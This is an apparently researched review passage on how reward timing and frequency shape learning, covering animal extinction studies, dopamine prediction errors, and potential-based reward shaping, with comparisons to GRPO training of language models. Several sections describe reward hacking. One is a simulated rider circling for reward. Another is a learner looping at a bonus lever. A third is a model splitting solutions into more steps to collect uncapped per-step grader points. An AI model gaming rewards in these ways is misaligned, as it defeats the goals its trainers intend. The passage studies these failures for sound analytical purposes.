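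### Persistence after intermittent reward

Extinction is the decline of a trained behaviour when its reward stops. Behaviour usually lasts longer during extinction if only some responses had earned a reward than if every response had. Lloyd Humphreys reported this in 1939, and it is now called the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, tested whether intermittent reward makes behavior persist more after reward stops. Five adults pressed buttons for points. On one visit, every press of the correct button earned points. On the other, points became available about every 10 seconds. Most participants pressed more after points stopped on the visit with intermittent points. But pressing tended to continue after both kinds of training, and people also began pressing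 buttons that had never earned points.

A simple explanation is that an animal used to intermittent reward takes longer to notice that reward has stopped. If each response independently has a one-in-four chance of being rewarded, the chance that any eight in a row earn nothing is about 10 per cent (0.75⁸). Eight failures are therefore weak evidence of a change, whereas even one failure is new to an animal that has always been rewarded.

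The psychologist Abram Amsel proposed an explanation based on emotion. An animal that expects food and gets none becomes frustrated, and the frustration lasts into its next attempt. Under partial reinforcement, that next attempt sometimes earns food, so the animal learns to keep responding while frustrated. When reward stops for good, every attempt causes frustration, which now prompts the animal to try again. An animal that always got food in training never learned to respond while frustrated, so it gives up sooner.

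E. J. Capaldi explained persistence by memory instead of emotion. The animal remembers that its last attempt earned nothing, and if the next attempt is rewarded, that memory becomes a signal for reward. During extinction, the animal always remembers a failure, so it keeps responding. On this account, the order of successes and failures matters because a failure increases persistence only if a success follows it.

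Both accounts have trouble explaining an experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1999. He trained each pigeon with some signals that always led to reward and others that only sometimes did, in mixed order. Since a bird could carry frustration, or the memory of a failure, from one signal into a rewarded attempt at another, both accounts predict that it would persist equally with both kinds of signal. But the birds persisted longer with the signals that had only sometimes led to reward. Other researchers have since found the same in rats.

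Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, propose that an unrewarded response does not erase what the animal has learned but builds up a separate tendency not to respond. In their model this inhibition grows by a fixed fraction of the distance left to its maximum:

new inhibition = old inhibition + learning rate × (1 − old inhibition)

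At a learning rate of 0.1, a failure raises inhibition from 0 to 0.1, but adds only 0.04 if inhibition is already 0.6. A bird that has often pecked for nothing begins extinction with inhibition already built up, so its behaviour changes more slowly than that of a bird that has always got food and starts from zero.

To test this, they trained four pigeons with coloured rectangles on a screen. Two of the colours brought a reward about a quarter of the time. For one of these, they removed the key whenever no reward was due, so the birds could not make unrewarded pecks. Pecking for that colour then declined about as fast as pecking for a colour that had always brought a reward, while pecking for the other intermittently rewarded colour lasted longer.

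This supports the idea that failed responses matter, and not just the absence of food. But the experiment used only four birds, and the researchers measured the decline against the first day of extinction, when the birds pecked unusually fast at the colours on which their pecking had never failed to earn food. Part of the decline was this burst wearing off, as Seitz and colleagues acknowledge.

### When intermittent reward does not help

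Partial rewards can make people choose an option more often after training but less often during it. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) had adults choose repeatedly between an option the experimenters wanted to promote and an alternative. Partial rewards made people choose the promoted option less during training and more after the rewards stopped, but the later gain was much smaller than the earlier loss. In a second experiment, partial rewards increased choices of the promoted option overall when the alternative was unattractive, and reduced them when it was attractive.

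Hochman and Erev's explanation resembles Capaldi's. They propose that people recall past occasions that followed similar results and pick the option that gave the most reward then. Their model fit best when "similar" meant that the last four results matched in order. If an option gives a reward at random half the time, four failures in a row come up once in sixteen sequences, and some of those were followed by a reward. Someone who was always rewarded has no such experience when four attempts fail. An attractive alternative weakens the effect because people remember getting better results from it.

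The effect is also missing from some kinds of learning. In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, Cazares (2025) taught mice to fear a tone by following it with a mild electric shock, and measured how long they froze when they heard it. Some mice got a shock after every tone and others after half of the tones. In later extinction sessions without shocks, both groups stopped freezing at about the same pace. Changing the length of the tone, the strength of the shock, and the number of tones and training days did not produce the expected effect, and neither did following only one tone in ten with a shock. A few comparisons did differ. For example, mice shocked after half of the tones froze more on some later memory tests, but freezing did not consistently rise or fall as shocks became rarer.

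Freezing may depend less on schedules than food-seeking does, since a mouse that stops freezing too early risks being eaten. The training may also have been too compressed, since the rodent studies that found clearer effects gave one trial a day over 5 to 13 days. In people, by contrast, intermittent shocks have consistently made learned fear last longer. The effect therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and the training, and does not hold for all intermittent consequences.

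### Persistence after frequent reward

A different line of research found that more frequent reward makes behaviour more persistent. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) compare behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and resistance to disruption as its mass. Two behaviours can occur at the same rate but differ in how easily they are disrupted, just as a heavy object is harder to stop than a light one moving at the same speed.

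In a 1974 experiment, Nevin trained pigeons to peck a key under two alternating signals. They could earn about 60 food rewards an hour during one signal and about 20 during the other. He then disrupted their pecking by giving them free food in the breaks between signals. Pecking fell by a smaller proportion during the signal with more frequent rewards. Nevin compared proportions because the birds already pecked somewhat faster during that signal. In the same research, pecking during that signal also lasted longer when reward stopped.

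Momentum theory seems to contradict the partial reinforcement extinction effect, since rewarding every response is the richest schedule. Nevin and Grace reconcile them by separating two effects of frequent reward. Frequent reward gives behaviour more "mass", but it also makes the end of reward a bigger change in the animal's situation. A bird trained on 60 or 20 rewards an hour is already used to many unrewarded pecks, so when reward stops, mass matters more and pecking lasts longer under the signal for the richer schedule. A bird rewarded for every peck faces conditions quite unlike its training when reward stops, and this can outweigh the extra mass. Free food between signals does not stop pecks from being rewarded, so richer reward should make behaviour more resistant to that kind of disruption.

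Extinction has no close counterpart under GRPO, because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. When a trained behaviour disappears, the more likely cause is that later training rewarded something else, as when a model stops refusing harmful requests. This is closer to Nevin's disruption than to extinction, but his results with pigeons are not evidence that frequent reward would protect a language model's behaviour in the same way.

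### Persistent behaviour and valued goals

Extinction removes the reward but not the animal's desire for it, whereas devaluation reduces the desire. After training with intermittent reward, a rat that presses a lever 200 times without getting food may still want food and expect it to come. If the same rat stops pressing once it is full, its persistence was goal-directed.

Persistence is also a poor measure of how much an animal values something. Nevin and Grace treat preference and resistance to disruption as two measures of the same thing, and report that animals usually prefer the situations in which their behaviour is hardest to disrupt. In the partial reinforcement extinction effect, however, behaviour can last longer after intermittent reward even though the animal would prefer to be rewarded every time.

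Hu and colleagues' third experiment measured both how well pressing persisted and how much it depended on wanting the food. Among rats that still liked the pellets, pressing persisted better on the rich lever than on the lean one after the food stopped, as momentum theory predicts. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed far less on both levers. Most of the extra persistence on the rich lever therefore depended on wanting the food. This persistence also helps explain why devaluation had a larger effect on the rich lever, since there was more pressing to reduce.

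Behaviour that fails a devaluation test may still serve a goal. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of a man who has a beer every day after work. He may keep drinking it after he stops caring about the taste, because it is part of a relaxing evening, which he still wants. An experimenter who devalued only the taste would conclude that the drinking was a habit, and would have to devalue the relaxing evening to detect the goal.

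## What brain recordings and patient studies show about reward timing

Behaviour alone rarely shows why a late reward teaches less, or whether rewards spaced further apart teach more. To investigate both questions, neuroscientists have recorded dopamine and studied patients whose brain damage impairs one kind of learning but spares another.

### Prediction errors and the dopamine window

Cells in the midbrain release dopamine into the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. These cells, as Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, fire in a burst when events turn out better than expected and go quieter than usual when events turn out worse. The dominant theory is that they signal a reward prediction error. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains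 behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, give the usual formula, which in words is:

prediction error = reward + discount factor × value of the next moment − value of the current moment

The value of a moment is the total reward the animal expects from then on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone without warning, one step before it gets a sip of sugar water worth 1. The mouse at first expects nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first sip gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the mouse moves its estimate halfway towards what it got, the tone's value becomes 0.5. On the next trial, the tone gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, because the mouse's prospects have improved, and the sip gives an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. After many trials, the tone has a value of 1. It then gives an error of 0.9, and the sip gives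 none. If the sip doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

With learning, the prediction error moves from the reward to the first event that predicts it. An animal can therefore learn from a late reward through a chain of earlier events that each acquire value, which is similar to Hull's explanation of why a tone makes up for delay. GRPO also compares reward with an expectation, the group's average score, but it does so once per answer, while the brain, according to the theory, does so constantly.

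For a prediction error to change behaviour, dopamine has to reach the right synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while they can still change. *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* describes the usual account. Dopamine cells respond about a tenth of a second after a reward, which allows synapses between the striatum and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to change so that they tie the reward to the response before it. In animals, dopamine cells also respond less to a reward after a long delay than to an equal reward after a short one.

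Experiments on sorting images into categories give a rough idea of how long the window at the synapse stays open. Some categories follow a rule that people can put into words. Others combine several features in a way that is hard to describe, and people learn them gradually by practice. Valentin, Maddox and Ashby (2014) report that people learn the second kind best when feedback comes half a second after they respond, and much worse when it comes 2.5 seconds or more after. Delays of up to 10 seconds do not affect how well people learn rules. These figures come from people's accuracy, so they measure the window only indirectly.

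Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026) asked how people learn where one category ends and another begins. If people store the boundary in memory, it should drift during long pauses between trials and make learning worse. If they instead learn which response goes with which image, late feedback should harm learning. The delay of feedback affected learning, but the length of the pauses did not.

GRPO has no such window because the training program stores every token, including the earliest, until the score arrives.

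### Immediate and delayed feedback in different brain regions

People can still learn from feedback that arrives too late for the dopamine window, but they seem to use a different part of the brain. In *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, Foerde and Shohamy (2011) tested people with Parkinson's disease, which deprives the striatum of dopamine. The patients learned poorly from immediate feedback but had no such difficulty when it was delayed by a few seconds. Brain scans of healthy people showed activity in the striatum when they learned from immediate feedback and in the hippocampus when they learned from delayed feedback. The hippocampus also helps store memories of particular events, and people later remembered events better when the feedback had been delayed.

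A follow-up study found the opposite pattern in people with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. They had trouble learning from delayed feedback but not from immediate feedback, as Röhlinger, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2025) report in *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback*.

The opposite deficits in the two patient groups are stronger evidence than either deficit alone. If delayed feedback were simply harder to learn from, both groups should have had more trouble with it, but the Parkinson's patients had trouble only with immediate feedback. In healthy people the two learning systems can produce the same behaviour, so a difference in where the brain learns does not imply a difference in what the person does, let alone what the person wants.

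The delay at which one system takes over from the other is less clear. The follow-up used delays of one and seven seconds, and Ortu, Skavhaug and Vaidya (2013), in *Timescales of learning in the basal ganglia and the hippocampus*, propose testing every delay from one second to ten. They also ask whether the hippocampus is incapable of learning from immediate feedback or whether another region prevents it from doing so. Foerde, Braun and Shohamy (2012) found that Parkinson's patients who learned poorly from immediate feedback had unusually good memory for the events that came with it, so the hippocampus may have been active even without a delay.

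Röhlinger and colleagues studied how the brain connects late feedback to the right choice. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 35 people who chose between two images or two melodies, and learned one or seven seconds later whether they had won or lost a few cents. The feedback was always a picture. When it was late, a signal linked to the brain's visual areas was stronger if the person had chosen between images than if they had chosen between melodies. The signal's size also varied with the prediction error. Röhlinger and colleagues suggest that the brain briefly reactivates the chosen image when the feedback comes. This would be a form of credit assignment, since it would link the choice to its result.

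The separation between the two systems is weaker in children. In *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning*, Falck, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested about 140 children aged six and seven, and most of them again two years later. Feedback came after one second or five, and the children were about equally accurate with both. Those with a larger striatum learned better from both kinds of feedback. Those with a larger hippocampus learned better from delayed feedback, but the association was small (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match) and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out children who had learned poorly. The association with immediate feedback was almost as large (0.12) but not significant. The size of a brain region is a cruder measure than its activity, so the study doesn't contradict the scans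 of adults.

### Whether delay favours habits or explicit learning

Urcelay and Jonkman's rats kept pressing for delayed pellets even when they were full of them, and Perez and Urcelay found signs of weaker goal-directed control in people after delayed messages. These findings conflict with a prediction from memory research, which often links the striatum to habits and the hippocampus to knowledge people can put into words. Falck and colleagues, for example, describe the system that responds more to immediate feedback as one that supports habitual memory, so delayed reward should produce fewer habits.

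Part of this conflict comes from two meanings of "habit". In memory research, a habit is usually a response that someone has learned gradually through feedback. In a devaluation test, it is an action that someone keeps taking after they no longer want its result. Someone who has gradually learned to choose the blue card might stop as soon as its prize becomes worthless, which would make the choice a habit only in the first sense. Activity in the striatum doesn't show whether a choice is a habit in the second sense, because parts of the striatum also support goal-directed action.

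The tasks differ too. In the memory experiments, a person makes one choice, waits, and then gets feedback on it. Falck and colleagues even kept the picture and the child's choice on the screen during the wait. The rats in Urcelay and Jonkman's study and the people in Perez and Urcelay's could keep acting during the wait, which made it less clear what had earned the reward. The length of the delay is a less likely explanation, at least for people, because Perez and Urcelay's five-second delay was about as long as those in the memory experiments.

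Damage to the hippocampus has opposite effects in the two kinds of task. It makes people worse at learning from delayed feedback, but rats with such damage were less impaired by delay than healthy rats. This may be because the hippocampus links a late reward to whatever is most closely connected with it in memory. A person at a screen would link the reward to the choice they just made, while a rat may link it to the box and therefore less to the lever.

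Delay would then favour explicit learning when it is clear which action earned the reward, and would weaken knowledge of what an action produces when this is unclear. This fits Urcelay and Jonkman's second experiment, in which time in the box without food made rats sensitive to devaluation despite the delay. But it is an inference across species and procedures. To test it directly, researchers could give people late feedback, let only some of them act during the wait, and then make the reward worthless.

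Research on category learning casts doubt on the idea that delay strengthens habits directly. *Toward a dual-learning systems model of speech category learning* explains that late feedback impairs the automatic learning of responses because it interferes with the dopamine signal. If lever pressing becomes a habit in the same way, a 20-second delay should make the habit form more slowly. This favours the other explanation of the rats' behaviour, that they learned too little about the lever.

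Vahedi and colleagues came closest to testing whether delayed feedback gives people more deliberate control. People find it easier to act to win something and to hold back to avoid a loss than to hold back to win or act to avoid a loss. The researchers expected delayed feedback to shrink this bias because learning would rely less on the striatum. They showed 56 people four patterns. The right response was to press a key for two of them and to do nothing for the other two. In each pair, one pattern offered a chance to win 10 points and the other a risk of losing 10. The right response brought the better result 80 per cent of the time.

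Half the participants saw the result 0.5 seconds after the program confirmed their choice, and half saw it after 6.5 seconds. The first group had longer pauses between trials, so the groups differed in delay but not in how often feedback came. Both groups showed a strong bias, and delay had no detectable effect on it, but the experiment could not rule one out. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.18 in either direction as negligible (in log odds, a measure of how likely a correct choice is). The plausible range for the difference was much wider, from −1.55 to 0.95.

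They also fitted models to people's choices to find out where the bias comes from. In the best-fitting model, the bias arises during the choice itself, when the prospect of winning adds to the tendency to act. A model in which people learned more from rewarded actions and less from punished inaction fitted slightly worse, though the best model varied from person to person. If the bias does arise during the choice, we have less reason to expect the timing of feedback to change it.

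None of these experiments on feedback in people made a reward unwanted after training. They show how well people learned and which brain regions took part, and Vahedi and colleagues' study also shows how strongly an automatic tendency influenced choices. They do not show whether people trained with early and late feedback pursued different results.

### Learning more from rewards that are further apart

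The time between rewards can affect learning even when the delay between cue and reward stays the same. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. Nineteen mice waited about 60 seconds between trials, and another 19 waited about 600. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first got 50 rewards a day and the second got six. The researchers counted how many rewards each mouse needed before it began to lick after the tone in anticipation of the sugar water.

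The mice with short waits needed an average of 94 rewards to learn, excluding two that never did, while those with long waits needed 8.8. Other groups followed almost the same rule, except when the wait was an hour.

| Wait between trials | Mice in group | Rewards before licking to the tone | Wait × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 94 | 94 minutes |
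| 300 seconds | 6 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 19 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 5 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits of 30 to 600 seconds between trials, mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when the wait was ten times as long, so the total training time they needed stayed about the same. With an hour between trials, the mice needed fewer rewards than any other group, but more than the 1.3 that this proportional rule predicted.

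The number of rewards needed before dopamine responded to the tone fell in the same proportion. Burke and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, to compare five mice from the 60-second group with seven from the 600-second group. Dopamine began to rise in response to the tone after 36 rewards in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group, well before the licking began in both. The rule also held for punishment. Mice that got shocks three times further apart learned to freeze at a warning sound after a third as many shocks.

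Longer waits also mean fewer rewards a day, more time in the apparatus and fewer tones, any of which might have helped. Burke and colleagues tested these explanations separately:

- Mice that got only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned no faster per reward than the original 60-second group. This remained true when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards.
- Mice with 600 seconds between rewards still learned quickly when other tones, which never led to sugar, sounded about every minute.
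- Mice that got two helpings of chocolate milk during each long wait needed 12 rewards. This was more than the 8.8 without the milk but far fewer than the 27 or so expected if any treat counted as a reward. The interval that mattered was mainly the one between rewards of the same kind.

Partial reinforcement had a similar effect. When sugar followed only half of the tones, with trials still 60 seconds apart, the average interval between rewards doubled to about 120 seconds. The mice then needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94, so they learned after about as many tones as mice that got sugar every time. But they ended up licking less than half as much, and two of the ten never learned to lick to the tone, although their dopamine came to respond to it. When only a tenth of the tones led to sugar, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about five rewards.

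In August 2026 the journal published a *Publisher Correction*, which only realigned some plots in one figure and changed none of these results.

The sugar came whether or not a mouse licked, so the experiment measured how soon mice came to expect sugar, not what they would work for. If the same rule held for lever pressing, the rats on rich and lean schedules in Hu and colleagues' first experiment should have learned about equally well what each lever produced, because they spent equal time at the levers. Ignorance would then be an unlikely explanation for the rich group's failure in the devaluation test, and habit a better one.

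### Looking back from the reward

Burke and colleagues explain their rule with a theory that members of the same laboratory had proposed earlier. Its name is "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. In the prediction-error theory, an animal learns what to expect after a tone. In ANCCR, it looks back from each reward and learns how often a tone came before it. It then turns this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

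chance of reward after a tone = chance that a tone came before a reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of tones)

If a mouse hears twelve tones an hour and gets six rewards, each after a tone, the forecast is 1 × 6/12, or one half.

The two parts of the calculation have to cover the same stretch of the past, because the world may have changed over time. A mouse can update the two rates continuously, but it can update the first part only when a reward comes. Suppose that with 60 rewards an hour, each reward moves the estimate 1 per cent of the remaining distance. With six rewards an hour, each has to move it about 10 per cent to cover roughly the same length of time. The mouse therefore learns ten times as much from each reward when rewards are ten times rarer.

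ANCCR fitted the mice's learning better than two older theories, which both predicted that longer waits would increase total training time. One was a prediction-error model that allowed the time between trials to have value. It came closer when the researchers made its learning rate grow with the interval between rewards, but prediction-error theory doesn't explain why it should.

Missing rewards provided another test. In the numerical example, the tone has a value of 0.5 after one sip, so a missing sip would immediately give an error of −0.5. The dopamine response to the tone and the dip for a missing reward should therefore develop together. In mice rewarded after half the tones, dopamine responded to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials but dipped for missing rewards only after about 107. ANCCR predicts this order because it treats a missing reward as an event only once the animal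 has learned the connection between tone and reward well. A prediction-error model could also produce this order if the animal learned that sugar was coming before it learned exactly when.

The same laboratory found further support for ANCCR in dopamine that rises steadily as a reward gets closer. The prediction-error theory has trouble explaining this, since a rise that happens every time should not be a surprise. Under ANCCR, animals hold events in memory for less time when events come in quick succession, and dopamine should rise steadily only then. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues tested this with an eight-second tone whose pitch changed as sugar delivery got closer. Dopamine rose steadily when trials were about 8 seconds apart but not when they were about 55 seconds apart. With the longer gap, it jumped more at the start of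 the tone. The pattern was similar when mice ran down a virtual corridor for sugar.

Qian and colleagues had already published results that ANCCR does not predict. They trained 30 mice to expect water after an odour, which it followed 75 per cent of the time. Some of the mice then also got water at other times without warning, while others got the same extra water after a different odour. The mice that got water without warning licked less after the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. The other group licked as before, and their dopamine response fell less. The same share of rewards followed the first odour in both groups, so a simple backward-looking measure cannot explain the difference.

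A prediction-error model can explain it if the wait between trials has a value of its own. The response to an odour is the value just after it minus the value just before it. With no discounting, if the odour is worth 0.75 and the wait is worth 0.1, the response is 0.65. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait to 0.4, the response falls to 0.35. The model's prediction for announced water depends on how it represents the wait. A model that always tracks the exact time since the last trial wrongly predicts a clear drop in both groups. Qian and colleagues found a representation that worked better, and neural networks they trained on prediction errors developed a similar one without having it built in.

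Each theory is best supported by different evidence. Qian and colleagues studied how animals respond when a familiar odour becomes less informative, while Burke and colleagues studied how many rewards an animal needs to learn about a new tone. A model that explains the first result might not explain the second, so Burke and colleagues' rule could be right even if ANCCR is wrong about what dopamine signals.

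There is also an alternative to the rule itself. Harris and Gallistel taught rats that a light predicted food and varied the timing. As eLife's *A matter of time* explains, the rats' learning speed depended on the time between food deliveries divided by the time between the light and the food. Food that comes every 100 seconds, 10 seconds after a light, gives a ratio of 10. Food that comes every 200 seconds, 20 seconds after a light, gives the same ratio, so rats should need about the same number of trials to learn either one. Whether a delay counts as long would then depend on how rare the reward is.

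Burke and colleagues always used the same delay between tone and sugar, so most of their results fit both rules. They argue that partial reinforcement separates the two. When only half of the tones lead to sugar, a mouse spends twice as much time per reward both between trials and during them. If the ratio includes all of this time, it stays the same, so the mice should have needed the same number of rewards to learn, but they needed only half as many.

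A rare success also counts for more under GRPO, but unlike in the mice, the increase isn't enough to make up for there being fewer successes. In a group of sixteen answers, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87, while eight right answers have a combined advantage of 8, about twice as much. Clock time has no effect on the model. If engineers paused training for ten minutes between updates, the next reward would change the model as much as it would have without the pause.

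## What mathematics says about sparse and dense reward

Researchers who train an artificial learner know its reward rule and learning rule exactly, so they can sometimes prove what changing the reward will do. The best-known proof concerns reward shaping, which makes a sparse reward denser by adding rewards along the way to speed up learning. The proof shows how a trainer can add these rewards without changing which behaviour earns the most reward.

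### Extra reward with a refund

Careless shaping can change the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

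In a smaller example, a learner has 30 steps to leave a building. It can reach the door at step 4, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To guide it, the trainer adds a bonus of 1 for every arrival at a lever on the way, which the learner can reach at step 2. Going straight to the door earns 11. Repeatedly stepping away from the lever and back for all 30 steps earns 15, because the learner arrives at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30. The learner gets the highest total, 24, by doing this until step 28 and then walking to the door, which earns 14 from the lever and 10 from the door.

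Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, proved that one kind of extra reward avoids this problem. The trainer gives each state, meaning each situation the learner can be in, a number called its potential. The extra reward for a step is then:

extra reward = discount factor × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

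A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy with this extra reward is also the best one without it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner in effect gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves.

Suppose the discount factor is 1 and a learner passes through states with potentials of 0, 3, 5 and 2. Its extra rewards are 3, 2 and −3, which add up to 2. This is the last potential minus the first, because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Discounting doesn't disturb the cancellation. At a factor of 0.9, the second state's potential adds 0.9 × 3 on the first step. The learner pays back the full 3 on the second step, but that step is one further into the future, so the repayment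 also counts as 0.9 × 3. Over N steps, the total is:

total extra reward = (discount factor)^N × last potential − first potential

The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so the first potential is the same for every policy. The other term disappears if the last state has a potential of zero, or if the task goes on forever with a discount factor below 1. Every policy then gets the same extra total, so their ranking doesn't change.

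In the building, the trainer can give the lever a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. The episode's final state must also have a potential of 0, even if time runs out while the learner is at the lever.

| Plan | Total with a bonus on every arrival | Total with the bonus refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | 11 | 10 |
| Keep returning to the lever for 30 steps | 15 | 0 |
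| Return to the lever until step 28, then go to the door | 24 | 10 |

With the refund, each plan earns the same total reward as it would if the lever gave none. The first and third plans tie because the door gives 10 whether the learner opens it at step 4 or step 30. To make the learner hurry, a trainer has to subtract reward for each step or use a discount factor below 1.

Klassen also gives the proof for single actions. With the extra reward, an action's value equals its old value minus the potential of the current state. That potential is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

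Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of extra reward is certain to be safe. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that other forms can still be safe in particular settings. In one case, the trainer may take back a bonus at any later point in the episode, provided that all of it has been taken back by the end.

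### How the guarantee can fail

The potential assigned to an episode's final state can change which ending the learner prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an episode can end in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At a discount factor of 1, the learner gets 1,000 for reaching the first state and 110 for reaching the second, because the episode ends before a later step can subtract the potential. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out.

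With this remedy, however, all episodes that miss the goal have the same total reward, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. A learner that stops one step from the door gets the same total as one that never left the start. Plain GRPO would therefore gain nothing from such rewards if it used only the total for each answer, because adding the same number to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Potential-based rewards can help only a method that uses the reward for each step separately.

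Many extra rewards in practice have no refund. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) discusses rewards that a language model wrote for other learners. Even a bonus that the learner can collect only once can change which route is best. In the building, suppose a lever gives a single bonus of 12 but is so far away that a learner who goes to it can no longer reach the door. The learner would still earn more by going to the lever. Bonuses for every step are riskier because they can favour longer episodes. In the school mathematics example, if a grader gives 0.2 points for each correct step and sets no limit, a model can earn two points instead of one by splitting a five-step solution into ten correct steps.

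A trainer may revise the potentials during training, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012, but the amount subtracted when the learner leaves a state must still match the reward added when it arrived. Some training methods store old experience and reuse it later, and Bahrpeyma warns that if a trainer then recalculates the reward for arriving in a state but leaves the amount subtracted for departing at its old value, the two no longer cancel.

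### What a refunded reward can still change

Potential-based rewards can make learning much easier without changing the best policy. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a learner is three steps from its goal, so the highest total reward it can get is −3. If the trainer uses the highest total from each position as that position's potential, a step towards the goal gives −1 − 2 + 3 = 0 and a step away gives −1 − 4 + 3 = −2. The learner finds out immediately whether it took a good step. The sum of the task reward and the extra reward has the same formula as a reward prediction error.

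In practice the potentials are estimates, because a trainer who knew the true values would not need to train the learner. Ng and colleagues tested estimated potentials on a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another version, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. A trainer can therefore reward subgoals densely without making them worthwhile to pursue for their own sake.

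Adding a dense, potential-based reward is also equivalent to changing the estimates a learner starts with. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its estimates of how good each state is. The two learners make the same updates throughout training, and under many rules for choosing actions they also behave identically.

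The equivalence holds for learners that keep a separate estimate for each combination of state and action, and Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks. In theory, adding the same number to every potential should make no difference, but Müller and Kudenko found that it changed how well neural networks learned.

The theorem also doesn't show that shaping helps, since a misleading potential is as safe as a good one. Bahrpeyma describes work by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong that partly explains the benefit. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task rather than the whole task.

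### Treating a means as an end

With potentials, a learner earns nothing extra by waiting in a promising state. Trainers who instead pay for every step spent there can get the worst possible behaviour, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show with an example of three states:

- The common state pays 0. An attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, ε.
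- The instrumental goal pays −1. The learner can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal pays a large amount, M, and then sends the learner back to the common state.

The learner aims to maximize its average reward per step. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A learner that always tries to move on needs about 100 steps to leave the common state, then one step at each of the other two. It earns 99 per round trip of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest average any policy can reach. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal and lose 1 on every step.

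Suppose the trainer raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 5, a twentieth of M. A round trip then earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. Staying there is now the best policy, although it was the worst under the original reward. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal has this effect, and 0.99 is less than 1 per cent of the reward at the terminal goal.

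Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for rewards that mix two things, the true reward of a state and its value, meaning what the learner can expect to earn from there on. Their formula for such a mixture, leaving aside changes of scale, is:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

However small the share β is, staying at the instrumental goal becomes the best policy once M is large enough and ε small enough. In the numerical example, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the learner there is one step away from 100. If value makes up 5 per cent of the mixture, staying at the instrumental goal gives a reward of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9 per step, while round trips average about 1.0. If the trainer used the same values as potentials, the extra reward for staying would be 97 − 97 = 0, so staying would still lose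 1 per step.

A reward can come to include value without anyone intending it. Trainers often have people choose between short clips of behaviour, then fit a reward to those choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. People would choose a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure over one in which it moves away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. The usual method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, so it assigns reward to moving closer in itself.

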